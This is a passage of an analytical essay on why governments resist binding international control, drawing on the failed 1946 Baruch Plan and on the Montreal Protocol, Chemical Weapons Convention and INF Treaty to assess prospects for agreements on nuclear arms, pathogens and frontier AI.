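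The Baruch Plan's ban on vetoing punishments for nuclear violations would probably have added little safety. Punishing a great power for building a bomb would have meant going to war with it, and a Security Council vote would have made that war lawful but no easier to win. But the ban gave the Soviet Union a reason to object to the plan that was unrelated to the control of uranium.

Baruch also kept the consultants' order of events. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the system of control was working, and he gave no date for this.

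### The Soviet answer

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out a system of control. Each country would pass laws to punish its own violators. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko explained in a private meeting that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. But the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. Gromyko rejected international ownership of nuclear plants and told the negotiators that the inspections Baruch wanted were incompatible with sovereignty.

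Each government had good reason to refuse the other's plan. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union still had a large army in Europe. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their main counterweight to that army in return for a promise to discuss inspections. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm against it.

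The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in a war that began with an invasion. Under the Baruch Plan, foreign geologists and plant managers would have learned where Soviet industry was and how weak parts of it were, information an enemy could use to choose bombing targets. The new Authority would have belonged to the United Nations, where the United States could usually count on a majority. The United States would also have kept its bombs until an undefined later stage, and it tested two more at Bikini Atoll within weeks of Baruch's speech.

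Both sides might have preferred a completed agreement to an arms race and still have refused to go first. Suppose a government gains G if the agreement succeeds and loses L if it takes the first step and the other side cheats. If it thinks the other side will keep its word with probability p, going first is worthwhile only if

p > L / (G + L).

If the loss is five times the gain, the government has to be more than 83 per cent confident that the other side will comply. If the two sides can divide the agreement into small steps, so that the first step risks a loss of only half the gain, just over 33 per cent is enough. The American plan had stages, but they began with raw materials, which meant foreign surveyors on Soviet soil, and dealt with bombs last. The United States also risked an early loss, because it could not take back knowledge it had shared. Acheson's committee estimated that even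 the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

Better-designed stages would probably not have been enough. In November 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved the idea two days later, according to Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either.

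The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and got no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Distrust and the fear of falling behind

The simplest explanation for the failure is that each government rationally feared the other would cheat. Even if everyone would keep an agreement, a government may refuse it because it expects a rival to gain more. The Americans would still have had far more people with bomb-building experience than any other country, so they could probably have rearmed first if the agreement had later collapsed. President Trump expressed the same fear in his remarks on superintelligence. A country that expects the winner to take everything has little interest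 in an agreement that makes everyone safer but lets a rival catch up.

If distrust is the main cause, resistance to outside authority should weaken when cheating becomes easier to detect or less rewarding. Governments' resistance should also be strongest where a single violation could be decisive, and weaker over postal services or air traffic.

### Attachment to an identity

States may also keep their weapons to preserve their sense of who they are. International relations scholars use "ontological security" to mean a state's or people's stable sense of identity, as distinct from physical safety. Lewis-Jones, drawing mainly on two earlier theorists, uses the idea to explain why nuclear-armed states rely on deterrence although it could destroy them. Brent Steele holds that states repeat foreign policies that fit the story they tell about themselves. Jennifer Mitzen adds that a rivalry can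 become a comforting routine, so that "conflict may benefit a state's identity even as it threatens its body".

Britain's decision to build a bomb fits this account. At a meeting in October 1946, while the UN talks were still going on, two ministers objected to the cost. An official later recalled that the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, replied that Britain had to have the weapon with a "bloody Union Jack" on top of it. Bevin had just had a bruising conversation with the American Secretary of State and did not want his successors spoken to in the same way.

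Lewis-Jones argues that survival cannot be what guides nuclear-armed states, because deterrence puts their survival at risk. This doesn't follow. If a government believes that deterrence carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of destruction, and that disarming unilaterally would carry a 2 per cent risk of conquest, it would keep its weapons in order to survive. Identity is a better explanation than survival when a government rejects an arrangement that it believes would make it safer.

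Identity can also be a reason to disarm. Lewis-Jones draws on Thomas Doyle, who argues that a liberal state contradicts its own values when it threatens to kill millions of civilians. Disarming could make such a state more secure in its identity, and Lewis-Jones hopes that rivals could then form a "common security" arrangement, in which adversaries seek safety together. But liberal governments have lived with this contradiction for eighty years, so pointing it out again may do little to persuade them.

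### Institutions that are hard to change

Some arrangements last mainly because they already exist. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that American nuclear forces will cost about 946 billion dollars between 2025 and 2034. That money supports laboratories, shipyards and military careers, and the people who know most about the weapons often have the most to lose from abolishing them. Politicians may also hesitate to write off what they have already spent, even though unrecoverable spending doesn't justify spending more.

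Some of this caution is sensible. If a new arrangement would save 1 billion dollars a year but cost 30 billion to set up, a government that looks only ten years ahead should keep the old one. In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof'*, a United Nations University paper, Day (2024) describes a less sensible tendency among governments to restore the previous system after a crisis because it feels safest, as they did after the 2008 financial crash.

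Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can also block the abolition of the veto, even if the other 192 UN member states ratify it. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of member states (now 129), including all five permanent members. Even if each of the five had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of all five agreeing would be only about 17 per cent.

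Change is still possible under this rule. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but by 1965 all four had ratified the amendment. None wanted to be the one that shut out the newly independent countries of Africa and Asia. However, the amendment kept the veto, so the permanent members gave up much less than they would by abolishing it.

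States can also avoid the amendment rule by writing a separate treaty. American officials argued in 1946 that Baruch's proposal left the Charter's veto intact, because countries would join the atomic agreement freely and accept its penalties in advance. This was legally reasonable, but a great power could decline to join.

### Sears: a threat to everyone becomes a threat from a rival

Leaders may believe that a danger threatens everyone and still put their own country first. Sears called the result "macrosecuritisation failure", where macrosecuritisation means securitisation on behalf of all humanity. No world body has the authority to declare an emergency for humankind and act on it, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. When they are rivals, each comes to see the danger mainly as something the others might use against it.

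The American position in 1946 shows how this can happen. In public, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead everywhere. Truman's private letter a few weeks later was about which countries would still be armed. Truman may well have held both concerns, but the letter guided what American negotiators could offer.

In his 2020 proposal for existential security, Sears kept nation-states among the main providers of protection, alongside global institutions. His explanation risks being circular, because a failure to cooperate is itself a sign of rivalry. To test it, researchers would have to measure how hostile the great powers were before the talks began. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations unconvincing. They look instead at ideas about time,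 because a warning of extinction requires people to think of humanity's future as something that could end.

### What would tell these explanations apart?

All four causes can operate at once, and a speech about sovereignty could reflect any of them. The causes differ in what should make a government change its mind.

| Main cause | Resistance should weaken when | Evidence from 1946 |
|---|---|---|
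| Distrust | Cheating becomes easier to detect or less rewarding | Strong: the two sides argued most about inspection, penalties and who would disarm first |
| Identity | The state finds another source of pride or status | Some: Bevin wanted the bomb partly for Britain's standing |
| Inertia | Institutions are new, or a shock disrupts them | Weak: the bomb and the UN were both about a year old |
| Great-power rivalry | Relations between the great powers improve | Strong: the wartime alliance was breaking down during the talks |

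Inertia can explain very little of the original refusal, because there were few habits or careers to protect. It probably explains more today, after eighty years in which both have built up. Distrust and rivalry are harder to tell apart. A government that only fears cheating should accept a deal once inspectors can reliably catch cheats, even if it dislikes the other side. On Sears's account, good inspectors would not be enough, because a government that wants to stay ahead will refuse even an agreement it expects everyone to keep. Gromyko's remark about Stalin points to rivalry, but it is one man's recollection, and Stalin may have wanted a bomb because he did not trust Truman.

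### Are citizens or governments the tighter constraint?

Many citizens support a democratic world government, although leaders often say their voters would never accept a stronger international authority. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports a survey experiment that compared support for different kinds of world government. It covered more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021, an average of about 2,500 per country. Oxford's politics department (DPIR) lists Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Colombia, Egypt, France, India, Kenya and Russia among the countries with high levels of support for a democratic world government that would deal with global issues such as climate change, peace and poverty. The United States was the exception, according to *New research*, a summary Ghassim and Pauli wrote for the campaign group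 Democracy Without Borders.

People also seem willing to strengthen the existing United Nations. In 2022 Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera published an experiment in which people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States compared invented designs for the organisation. Respondents generally wanted it to keep or increase its authority over member states, and wanted its decision-making bodies to represent citizens more directly. But their preferences, like those of governments, also depended on whether a reform would give their own country more influence or less.

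These results show that the public is more open to the idea than many leaders assume, but not that it would vote for a real proposal. People give up nothing by supporting a democratic world government in a survey, and each respondent can imagine one that agrees with them. In a real campaign, opponents would point out that India and China together have more than a third of the world's people and could have more than a third of the votes. Governments may find it harder to turn people against an organisation that already exists. Ghassim's *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* found that criticism by governments had only a limited effect on public support, and that the organisations could generally neutralise the criticism by defending themselves or reforming.

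Citizens have sometimes resisted more than their governments. The Swiss government wanted to join the United Nations in 1986, but about 76 per cent of voters rejected membership. Voters did not approve it until 2002, by 55 per cent to 45. The UN could function without Switzerland, but a treaty on nuclear weapons or frontier AI would achieve little without the United States, the only country in the survey where support was weak.

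Political institutions can also block what the public wants. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so senators from the seventeen least populous states, home to about 7 per cent of Americans, can block one. In China and Russia, a few leaders can ignore the majority. In most of the world, governments are probably a greater obstacle to giving up control than public opinion is, but in the United States both may be major obstacles.

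### The case for sovereignty

People have good reasons to want decisions made by their own national government, which can reflect a shared language, history and set of priorities that a world majority might not understand. In a world parliament of 1,000 seats divided by population, Norway would have at most one. Each Norwegian would be represented equally, but Norwegians as a people could lose every vote on a matter they cared about, such as fishing or the Arctic.

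National politics also makes it easier to hold leaders to account. Voters can follow the debates, know who made a decision and vote that person out. People already pay less attention to a more distant parliament. About 65 per cent of German voters took part in the European Parliament election of 2024, compared with about 83 per cent in the national election eight months later. A world parliament would be even more distant, and if it became despotic, nobody could escape abroad.

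Weak states often value sovereignty most, because it gives them a legal defence against strong ones. Many won their independence from empires that claimed to rule for the good of everybody. In 1960 the UN General Assembly voted 89 to none to declare that all peoples have a right to self-determination. Britain, France, Portugal and the United States were among the nine countries that abstained. Governments of former colonies have reason to ask who would control a new authority that claims to act for humanity. Sovereignty gave other states a common rule for condemning the US invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although it did not prevent either.

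Having separate governments can also protect people when some governments make mistakes. Around 1960, dozens of countries allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In the United States, an official named Frances Kelsey refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. A world medicines agency might have been as careful, but if it had approved the drug, American families would have had no second regulator to protect them.

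This case is strongest for democracies deciding their own affairs. Soviet citizens had no say in what Gromyko defended as Soviet sovereignty, and many governments have used sovereignty to shield the abuse of their own people. Sovereignty also gives people no vote on dangers that foreign governments impose on them. Norwegians can't vote on the size of the American or Russian arsenal, although a war between the two countries could ruin Norway's harvests. An international agreement that limited both arsenals would give Norwegians more self-government, because they would gain some influence over a decision that could kill them.

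### When attachment outlives its reasons

An attachment to sovereignty depends on these goods if it weakens when they are no longer at stake. The Pandemic Agreement protects accountability with a clause that denies the WHO any power over national laws. That clause should satisfy someone who opposed the treaty because they feared the WHO would order lockdowns, though they might still object to the cost or to the rules on sharing vaccines. If they keep warning about foreign lockdowns, they are no longer defending accountability against anything in the treaty.

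States can keep insisting on secrecy after the original reason for it has weakened. In 1946 the Soviet Union could hide whole factories from American bombers by keeping foreigners out. From the 1960s American satellites regularly photographed its territory, so keeping inspectors out did much less to hide the location of large sites. Excluding them could still hide what happened inside those sites, which was a good reason to limit inspectors' access to particular buildings but a weaker reason to bar them from the country.

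The Security Council is a more ambiguous case. Britain and France owe their vetoes to their position in 1945, and neither has cast one since 1989. They may be keeping the veto for status, but it may also still protect them, because other states drop proposals that they expect to be vetoed. The voting record therefore understates what the two countries would lose by giving it up.

In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for attachment to the status quo. Someone who opposes a change in one direction should say whether a change in the opposite direction would be an improvement. A government that opposes giving international inspectors more access to dangerous sites, for example, should say whether it would prefer them to have less. If it wants neither, it needs a reason to think the present amount is about right. The expense and effort of changing the rules may be a good reason,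 as may the risk of a bad transition.

Negotiators can also ask a reluctant government which safeguards would satisfy it. A government worried about spying might ask for inspectors from neutral countries, or for the right to cover sensitive equipment during a visit. If it gets these safeguards and then raises an unrelated objection, its stated fear was probably not the main obstacle. Neither side passed this test in 1946. The United States never defined the stage at which it would destroy its bombs, and the Soviet Union never explained how its inspectors would find a secret plant.

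## When have states accepted binding limits and inspection?

Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties despite their reluctance to give up control. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, a Canadian scholar of health law, and colleagues published the first synthesis of quantitative research on whether treaties work. They concluded that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims.

### What 224 studies found

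Hoffman's team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, but only about 82 gave enough detail to combine their results statistically. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier, gives the number of treaties as 53.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

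Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice associated with better treaty results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports no such link for complaint procedures, oversight or transparency rules. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups of countries also tended to do better.

This is weaker evidence against inspectorates than it looks. Keohane's reasoning suggested that inspectors can keep states honest without punishing anyone, but in his game states punish a cheat themselves by ceasing to cooperate. That works in trade, where a country can answer a new tariff with one of its own, and it may be why trade treaties succeeded with or without enforcement clauses. It doesn't work for human rights, because a government can't deter torture abroad by threatening to mistreat its own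 citizens. Arms control is closer to trade in this respect.

The treaties in the synthesis may also be unrepresentative. They make up about one in 4,700 treaties, and they aren't a random sample. In York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022), Poirier says "relatively few have been evaluated for impact". Researchers need data to evaluate a treaty, and agreements against rare disasters produce very little. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 to 1 per cent. The chance of 30 years without one rises from 55 to 74 per cent, so 30 quiet years would be only weak evidence that the treaty had worked. We don't know which way this selection biases the overall result, because researchers may also prefer to study famous treaties, which could be more effective than the rest.

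Selection effects complicate these results, as they do the evidence on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Simmons and Hopkins argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract states already willing to comply and still change their behavior. Enforcement clauses raise the same problem, because governments may accept penalties mainly where they expect to comply anyway. The average result is therefore a good reason to doubt that a new treaty will work by default, but it can't show why a particular treaty worked.

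Three agreements are more useful here because they changed what powerful states did. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was between the United States and the Soviet Union, so it falls outside Hoffman's synthesis, which covered only treaties among more than two countries.

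| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | INF Treaty (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave up what | All countries gave up a group of useful chemicals, rich countries first | Eight states gave up declared stockpiles | Two superpowers gave up a class of missile |
| How others could see cheating | Government reports and air samples | Inspections of declared sites and, on request, any other site | Rival inspectors until 2001, then satellites and spies |
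| What defectors lost | Trade with members | Some trade, and sometimes voting rights | The other side's restraint |
| What came first | A scientific alarm, then leaders' choices | Long talks, then the end of the Cold War | A new Soviet leader |

### Montreal: making it expensive to stay out

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries soon banned them in most spray cans, where cheap alternatives existed. For other uses, manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much and stopped looking for them around 1981.

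The 1987 protocol required a 50 per cent cut by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 made this a ban. A common explanation for its success is that industry already had substitutes. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested this by comparing the number of patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes with the number on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The protocol increased patents by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method gave smaller increases, of 135 and 180 per cent. Patents rose gradually after 1987, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would probably have filed them all at once.

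Companies mostly developed the substitutes after governments agreed to limit CFCs. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but companies still had to learn how to make them cheaply and whether they were safe. It helped that the first cuts were easy, because users could recycle CFCs and waste less. As the substitutes improved, governments could agree on stricter limits.

The protocol also made staying out costly. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993, unless a non-member could show that it was following the rules anyway. If complying costs a country 50 million dollars a year, and it earns 1 million a year from the affected trade with each other country, joining becomes cheaper than staying out once more than 50 others have joined. Each new member increases the pressure on the rest.

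Under the Montreal Protocol, poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid for the switch to substitutes. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund. In November 2026 members promised it another 695 million dollars for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Every country now belongs to the protocol, and together they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

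Scientists can detect large-scale cheating without entering a factory, because the gases escape into the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. The method still has gaps. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the protocol now also covers, are higher than governments report. In November the members failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

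Luck and leadership mattered too. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, overruled opponents of the Montreal Protocol in his own administration. Britain, the main European opponent, had just finished its turn chairing the European Community, so countries that wanted strict limits led the Community's negotiators.

### Chemical weapons: inspection without much punishment

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States nearly 28,000. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, but Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes, the entire declared stockpiles of eight states.

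The superpowers could do without chemical weapons because troops with masks and protective suits can fight through a gas attack, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter a major war. American manufacturers also lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members and they feared losing exports.

Routine inspections cover declared weapons sites and civilian plants that handle listed chemicals. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The other member has no right to refuse, although it can cover secret equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

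In the nearly 30 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member has requested a challenge inspection of another. A government that did so might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Britain didn't request one in 2018, after blaming Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent. Russia denied responsibility, and had finished destroying its declared stockpile only months earlier. But inspectors who watch a state destroy its declared weapons can't show that it has no others.

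Syria is the convention's worst failure. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Within weeks Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in the middle of a civil war, which few people would have thought possible a year before. But it kept some capability. Investigators later held Syrian forces responsible for several chemical attacks, including a sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack in Douma in 2018.

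Russia vetoed a renewal of the joint UN and OPCW investigation in November 2017. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018, but not under the convention's authority. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for gassing civilians. A credible threat of force achieved more in Syria in a few weeks than the suspension did in years. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, similarly finds that many international bodies have no direct enforcement power and may have to rely on others.

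Governments took decades after the first gas atrocities to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and in 1925 governments banned its use but not its possession. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, including one that killed thousands of Kurds in Halabja in 1988, added urgency to talks already under way. The end of the Cold War made agreement much easier, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped a demand that the United States be allowed to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every state with chemical weapons had joined.

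### The INF Treaty: rivals at the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The difference mattered less than it might seem, because both countries still had longer-range missiles that could hit the same targets.

The Soviet Union rejected foreign inspectors in 1946 as incompatible with sovereignty, but it accepted them under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. American inspectors kept a permanent post outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors kept one at a plant in Utah. The Americans could X-ray missile canisters leaving Votkinsk, because a long-range missile that the treaty allowed had a first stage much like that of a banned missile. Each side could also make short-notice inspections,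 initially 20 a year and later 10.

The United States, like the Soviet Union, was reluctant to accept inspection. American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site, but they dropped the demand in August 1987, partly because American agencies and weapons makers did not want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings. Both sides found it easier to open a limited number of listed sites.

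Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, though the ban was permanent. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied that the missile flew far enough to break the treaty, and accused the United States of violating it too. Satellites can photograph a launcher but can't easily show a missile's range. Inspectors at a factory gate might not have settled the dispute, but they would have given both sides more evidence.

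The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a missile of the formerly banned type 16 days later. Losing the other side's restraint was the treaty's built-in penalty for cheating, and it deters cheating only while each side values that restraint. By 2019 American commanders also wanted such missiles for use against China, which had never joined the treaty. Admiral Harry Harris had told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's land-based force would have violated it.

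Mikhail Gorbachev chose to accept limits before any catastrophe had happened. Reagan had proposed removing these missiles in 1981, when few people expected the Soviet Union to agree. Gorbachev took power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on the arms race. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that the United States also limit its missile defence programme. Pressure helped too, because the American missiles that had arrived in Europe from 1983 gave him something to bargain for. But earlier Soviet leaders had responded to the same missiles by walking out of the talks.

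### Does reform need a catastrophe?

In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that the world's main institutions change greatly only after a crisis. He notes that the League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He accepts that states can sometimes act swiftly without a crisis, and gives the Montreal Protocol as an example.

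The United Nations is good evidence for the claim, but the war also left a group of allied victors who could write the rules and give themselves permanent seats on the Security Council, besides frightening people. The atomic bomb had no such effect. Governments signed the UN Charter six weeks before Hiroshima, the Baruch Plan failed soon after the bombing, and the IAEA did not open until 1957.

Studying only successful institutions also makes crises seem more important than they are. If major crises happened at random about once every five years and had no effect on treaties, there would still be about an 86 per cent chance (1 − e⁻²) that at least one occurred in the ten years before any given treaty. A fairer test would also count the crises that produced little.

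The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only after Sweden detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions. One requires states to give early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the other sets out how they help each other afterwards. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and perhaps several thousand more will have died of cancer. COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people, yet governments have only amended the International Health Regulations and adopted a Pandemic Agreement that does not yet bind any state.

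How much a reform required governments to give up explains these results better than the size of the disaster, which would predict the opposite. Under the Chernobyl conventions, governments had to report accidents and offer help, but they kept control of their own reactors. Even the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, without inspectors. After COVID-19, governments argued over vaccines, patents and control of pathogens, all worth a great deal of money.

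The Montreal Protocol shows that a warning can be enough to make states accept binding limits, even without a disaster. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but did not firmly attribute it to CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments had signed the protocol. Nobody could identify large numbers of victims. Smallpox eradication did not need a new disaster either.

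A crisis and an alarm can both convince leaders of a danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted IAEA inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had carried at least a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. This belief better explains why the superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty than which states accepted inspection, since the treaty did not cover the superpowers' own arsenals with inspections. A crisis therefore makes reform more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

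### Which conditions hold today?

In all three treaties, the main participants could manage without what they gave up. That condition may be the most important, because it made the others easier to meet. The table assesses today's hazards against this condition and four others drawn from the treaties.

| Condition | Nuclear arms | Pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| States can manage without what they give up | **Partly.** They can spare extra missiles, but not the few they rely on for deterrence | **Mostly.** Few armies need biological weapons, but medical research needs dangerous microbes | **No.** Nothing else does the same job |
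| Others can see cheating in time | **Mostly,** where inspectors have access | **Rarely.** Legal and illegal laboratories look alike | **Partly.** Large data centres are visible, but internal use and copied models are not |
| Defectors soon lose something | **Yes.** Rivals can rearm | **No.** Countries that report outbreaks often lose more | **Not yet,** but members could cut off chips |
| The states that matter take part | **No.** Nothing limits the three largest arsenals | **Partly.** The United States has left the WHO | **No.** The United States and China have not joined this year's declarations |
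| Leaders fear the hazard more than the limit | **Partly.** They fear war, but also falling behind | **Partly.** They still disagree about who should pay | **No.** Leaders disagree about the danger |

The obstacles to a new nuclear arms agreement are mostly political. Inspectors counted missiles and warheads under the INF and New START treaties, so verification would not have to wait for new technology. The agreement would need to include China, because a treaty that leaves out a fast-growing arsenal can collapse, as the INF Treaty did.

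Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol on ozone lost trade, which gave them a reason to join. But a country that reports a new virus may lose trade because it cooperated. A fund that compensated countries for travel bans after an honest report would offset some of that loss. It would do nothing about a secret biological weapons laboratory, whose emissions nobody can measure from abroad.

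AI is the hardest case. Belfield's plan to reserve advanced chips for countries that meet common standards would work much like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. Hoffman's finding about small groups gives some support for starting with an agreement between the United States and China alone, but those two governments have the most to gain from winning the AI race.

Any such agreement would also become harder to enforce if dangerous AI abilities came to require less computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a "breaking point" at which a policy stops working because too many people have enough computing power to get around it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reviews methods such as tracking chips and warns that they are unlikely to withstand superintelligent AI.

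A limit on computing could bring that breaking point closer. The ban on CFCs rewarded companies for inventing safer chemicals, but a ban on very large training runs would reward AI companies for getting the same abilities out of smaller runs, which are harder to detect. To work as the Montreal Protocol did, an AI agreement would have to reward safety, for example by letting companies train larger models once they had shown that they could control their existing ones. Governments would first have to agree on how to test for that control, which is much harder than measuring a gas.

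Finke suggests making such a limit easier to accept by planning how to relax it. None of the arms and environmental treaties Finke surveys specifies what members must achieve before they can end it. Under the plan, a cap on the computing used for training would last for a fixed period, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. This might reassure a government that fears being stuck in a bad agreement. But if companies expected the cap to end on a known date, they could spend the whole period preparing to race again.
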